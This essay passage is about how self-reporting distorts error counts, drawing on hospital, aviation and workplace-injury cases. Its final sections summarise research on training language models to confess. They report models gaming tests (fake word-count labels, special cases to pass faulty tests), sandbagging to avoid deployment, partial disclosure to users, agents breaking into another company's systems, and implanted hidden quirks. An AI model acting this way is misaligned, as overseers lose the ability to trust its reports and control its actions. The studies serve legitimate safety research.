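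Random assignment can also be hard to keep in place. In December 2019, Italy's large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee. India's national rules for environmental audits, issued in August 2025, assign auditors by random selection, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. The rules leave fees and payment to later guidelines (*Corporate Affairs Bulletin*, 2025). Those details matter because, in the example above, a randomly assigned auditor with a fixed fee but no repeat measurements still gained 23,000 rupees by lying.

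## Reporting errors in hospitals and aviation

In Gujarat, researchers could measure the pollution that auditors had left out of their reports, but hospitals and aviation regulators often depend on people to report mistakes that nobody else noticed, including their own. A low number of reports can mean that people made few mistakes or that they reported few of them.

### More recorded errors in better-led hospital units

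In a 1996 study by Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson, hospital units with better leadership and teamwork had more recorded medication errors, though she had expected them to make fewer. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, she compared eight units chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators working independently of her read patients' charts daily, visited the units and collected confidential written reports from staff. They counted errors that had harmed patients or could have. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand days of patient care.

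Edmondson also surveyed nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 of 289 replied. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more recorded errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean that both measures ranked the units identically). The relationship became slightly stronger when she adjusted for how ill patients were, so sicker patients did not explain it.

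A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that clearly did not fit. In the most open unit, the nurse manager thought it essential not to punish mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a punitive unit who had made an error: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

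Edmondson concluded that staff in open units were more willing to report errors. Comparing errors by how they were found supports this. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching. For errors that the chart review also found, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, and detecting these errors depended less on staff being willing to speak. But with only eight units, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. The survey's measure of willingness to report also had no significant correlation with the error rate. Edmondson acknowledges that the study does not show that open units made fewer errors.

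The number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share that people report, so it can rank two units the wrong way round:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 50 | 30 |
| Share reported | 20% | 60% |
| Errors reported | 10 | 18 |

A hospital that judged these units by their number of error reports would rate unit A as better. But if unit A became exactly like unit B, its reports would rise by 80% while its errors fell by 40%.

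An independent check can help estimate both the number of errors and the share that staff report. Suppose staff in unit A reported ten errors, and a chart review finds 25, including five that staff had already reported. That suggests staff report about 20% of errors, so their ten reports imply about 50 errors in total. The estimate is only right if the review is equally likely to find reported and unreported errors. If the nurses who report errors also keep fuller charts, the review will be more likely to find reported errors, and the estimated total will be too low.

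Hospital staff may report only a tiny share of errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for every one that staff reported. At that rate, the number of reports would double if staff reported one more error in every thousand.

### Why NASA receives pilots' reports

Aviation has tried to increase reporting by changing who receives the reports and what happens to the people who send them. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a US pilots' association, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which found that people in aviation were not sharing safety information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, began a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. But the FAA can also punish people who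 break its rules, as Eisenbraun notes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a law review article. A pilot who reported a mistake would give evidence to the agency that could suspend their licence.

In August 1975, the FAA agreed that NASA would receive and analyse aviation safety reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the process. Anyone in aviation can send a report, including pilots, mechanics and flight attendants. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If not, NASA stamps the time on a strip with the sender's name, returns the strip as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then removes anything else that could identify the people involved. NASA promptly warns the FAA about urgent hazards, without giving names. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached confidentiality.

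The FAA does not use the report as evidence against the sender, and it can waive the penalty if it learns of the violation in some other way. Suppose a pilot accidentally flies at the wrong altitude, the usual penalty is a 60-day suspension, and there is a 10% chance that the FAA will find out without the pilot's help.

| Arrangement | Chance of suspension if the pilot says nothing | Chance if the pilot reports |
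|---|---|---|
| Report goes to the regulator, with no protection | 10% | 100% |
| Confidential report, with no waiver | 10% | 10% |
| Confidential report, with a waiver | 10% | 0% |

Confidentiality makes reporting safe, but only the waiver gives the pilot a selfish reason to report, because it saves an average of six days of suspension. If a controller probably saw the mistake and the chance of discovery is 50%, a report saves an average of 30 days, compared with less than a day if the chance is 1%. Pilots therefore have the most to gain from reporting violations that someone else may have noticed. AOPA says pilots often file reports to obtain the waiver, so the database probably overrepresents these violations.

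This makes the reports a poor measure of how often something goes wrong. If reports of near collisions rise from 100 to 150 in a year, near collisions may have become more common, or pilots may have reported 30% of them instead of 20%. Even if the number of incidents were known, calculating a rate would also require the number of flights. The system also excludes accidents, so it leaves out many of the mistakes with the worst results. But a regulator can act on a single report of a misleading chart or a badly placed runway sign without knowing a rate.

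### What the waiver does not cover

Protection from penalties can weaken accountability. A pilot who expects to avoid a suspension by filing a report has less reason to be careful, and passengers the pilot endangers may reasonably want more than an anonymous database entry.

The FAA grants the waiver only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years, and the person must prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. Reports about crimes and accidents go to the authorities with the names attached.

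The waiver removes the fine or suspension, but the FAA can still record a violation, so a pilot who benefits once would not normally qualify again for five years. These rules keep penalties for deliberate and repeated violations, where they are most likely to change behaviour. Some cases remain difficult, because a pilot may describe a deliberate shortcut as a mistake, and the threat of suspension can also make people more careful to avoid unintentional mistakes.

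Whether the waiver improves safety depends on how those effects compare. Suppose it makes pilots slightly less careful, raising violations from 1,000 to 1,050 a year, but also raises reports from 50 to 300. The waiver is worth having if the hazards revealed by the extra reports would have caused more than 50 violations of similar seriousness. In its guidance, the FAA assumes that a free flow of information makes the programme effective, but it does not estimate either effect.

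### Bonuses for reporting few injuries

Some employers do the reverse and reward workers when nobody reports an injury. At BP's Texas City refinery, workers' bonuses depended partly on low injury and illness rates. In March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180. An independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting dangerous conditions. *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, begins with this case, though the case alone cannot show whether the bonuses made workers report less.

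The GAO estimated that 22% of US manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates in 2010, while 14% rewarded them for safe behaviour, such as identifying a hazard. Customers may have encouraged the rewards for low injury rates. Among manufacturers doing contract work, 38% of those whose potential customers had asked for their injury rates offered such rewards, compared with 13% of the others.

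A bonus can create strong pressure to hide an injury. If 20 workers each lose a $100 bonus when one of them reports a sprained wrist, the report costs the injured worker $100 and the other 19 a total of $1,900. Several experts told the GAO that workers were most likely to stay silent when the injury was minor or easy to hide and the reward was large.

Research up to 2011 did not settle whether these schemes reduced accidents or just reports. The GAO found six studies of safety incentives. Three found that injury rates fell, but none measured how much of the fall came from workers reporting less. In one of these three, rewards for behaviour were followed by lower injury rates, while rewards for low rates had no effect. Two other studies found no effect on reporting, but both had limits. One covered only rewards for behaviour. The other covered rewards for low injury rates, but it asked nurses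 how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, and the nurses could not have counted injuries that colleagues had hidden from them.

Comparing minor injuries with ones that are hard to hide is more informative than looking at the total. Suppose a site records 40 minor and 10 serious injuries a year, then introduces a bonus and records 20 minor and 10 serious injuries. The total has fallen by 40%, but the unchanged number of serious injuries suggests hidden injuries more than safer work. The GAO cites a study that found a similar pattern at a large retail chain, where drug tests after accidents seemed to discourage workers from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide.

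Management in general seemed to matter more than any one scheme. Three of four studies found that workplaces that take safety seriously get more reports of injuries or accidents. This fits Edmondson's result, although all four studies had weaknesses in their methods. The US workplace-safety regulator uses injury records to choose which sites to inspect, so an employer whose workers hide their injuries may avoid an inspection.

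### Rewarding a model for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a way to reward a language model for reporting its own failures. After the model answers a user, a further instruction asks it for a "confession". In the confession, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. Because the same model writes the answer and the confession, this is self-reporting rather than review by a separate critic.

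During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. DeepSeek also rewarded its proof generator for honest self-assessment, but added that reward to the one for the proof. OpenAI's model can cheat on a test, keep the reward for passing, and earn another for admitting that it cheated. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. Unlike the FAA's waiver, OpenAI's method also protects deliberate violations. It therefore doesn't discourage cheating, and OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

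The reward model can make mistakes, so a model could earn rewards for false confessions. Barak and colleagues argue that true reports are usually more likely to be accepted. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Cheating then earns more reward on average. But if the reward model has a 50% chance of accepting a denial and a 90% chance of accepting a confession that points to the trick in the code, confessing earns more than denying.

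The argument is weaker for subtle cheating. If the reward model accepts a denial 98% of the time but wrongly rejects a complicated confession 5% of the time, denial earns slightly more reward on average. Confession training is therefore most promising for obvious cheating, which is also the easiest kind for a separate critic to catch.

OpenAI tested the argument with a task in which sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. A weak model that was bad at counting judged both the answers and the confessions. The model in training learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the judge more and more often. Yet by the end of training, it admitted the wrong lengths in its confessions in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the rule. When a confession points out a particular sentence, that sentence becomes easier to check, even for a weak judge.

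### How many failures went unconfessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of its most advanced models, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. That would be about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of its answers, but 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. A developer deciding how far to trust a confession that reports no violations therefore needs to know the model's recall (the share of violations it confesses) as well as the 4.4%.

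OpenAI says that almost all the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. This suggests that few were deliberate lies. The main limit of self-reporting as a replacement for review is that a model cannot report an error it has not detected, and asking it to check its answer again is subject to the shared blind spots described earlier.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved round of training. The trained model was much more likely to report that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction, whereas the untrained model had often been unsure. Part of the improvement may come from more thorough checking rather than greater honesty. To separate the two, researchers would need cases where the untrained model knowingly gives a false confession.

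Results were worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it more often admitted giving wrong answers without saying it had done so to stay below the limit. Someone who read only the confession would learn about the errors but not the motive, which is the more important problem.

Developers can also look for cheating in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Barak and colleagues gave an automated monitor the confession, either with this reasoning or instead of it. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, and in some it did better. They point out that many of these tests were about what had influenced an answer, which a confession is not designed to report. A model may also answer a confession's standard questions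 honestly but leave out a problem that the questions don't cover. Confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer.

### Later tests of self-reporting

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) shows why a separate place for admissions might help. In 97% of 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated, the agents recognised in their reasoning that passing the test conflicted with what the program was supposed to do. In 35%, they considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice. How much they told the user varied widely by model. Many disclosed only part of what they had done and used neutral language, such as calling a special case added to pass the test a "compatibility value". The study examined what agents told users and did not test OpenAI's confession training.

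Reporting a problem before cheating would be better than confessing afterwards. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models programming problems whose faulty tests rejected some correct solutions. Some agents had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both.

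| What the agent had | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both the reporting tool and the policy, six of the eight models never cheated, and the models solved about as many problems as before. Agents did not cheat in 98.7% of the attempts in which they used the tool, so they were using it instead of cheating, not to confess. Nearly all the reports correctly identified a fault in the tests, which made them useful to developers. But the study used only nine faulty problems, and cheating on them ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% without the tool or policy, so the size of the effect on other problems is uncertain. One of the two Gemini models cheated slightly more with either measure alone.

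Gomez connects this to an incident at OpenAI in which agents faced tasks that were impossible as configured and broke into another company's systems instead of reporting the faults. OpenAI has since proposed rewarding agents in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. Confession training, by contrast, rewards an agent for admitting later that it had continued.

Confessions can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on models with 14 hidden quirks that researchers had implanted. How often the models confessed varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model, trained to imitate a harmless one, also confessed in detail to bad goals that nobody had implanted, and the question largely determined what it confessed to. A developer should therefore look for evidence of a confessed behaviour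 before retraining the model.
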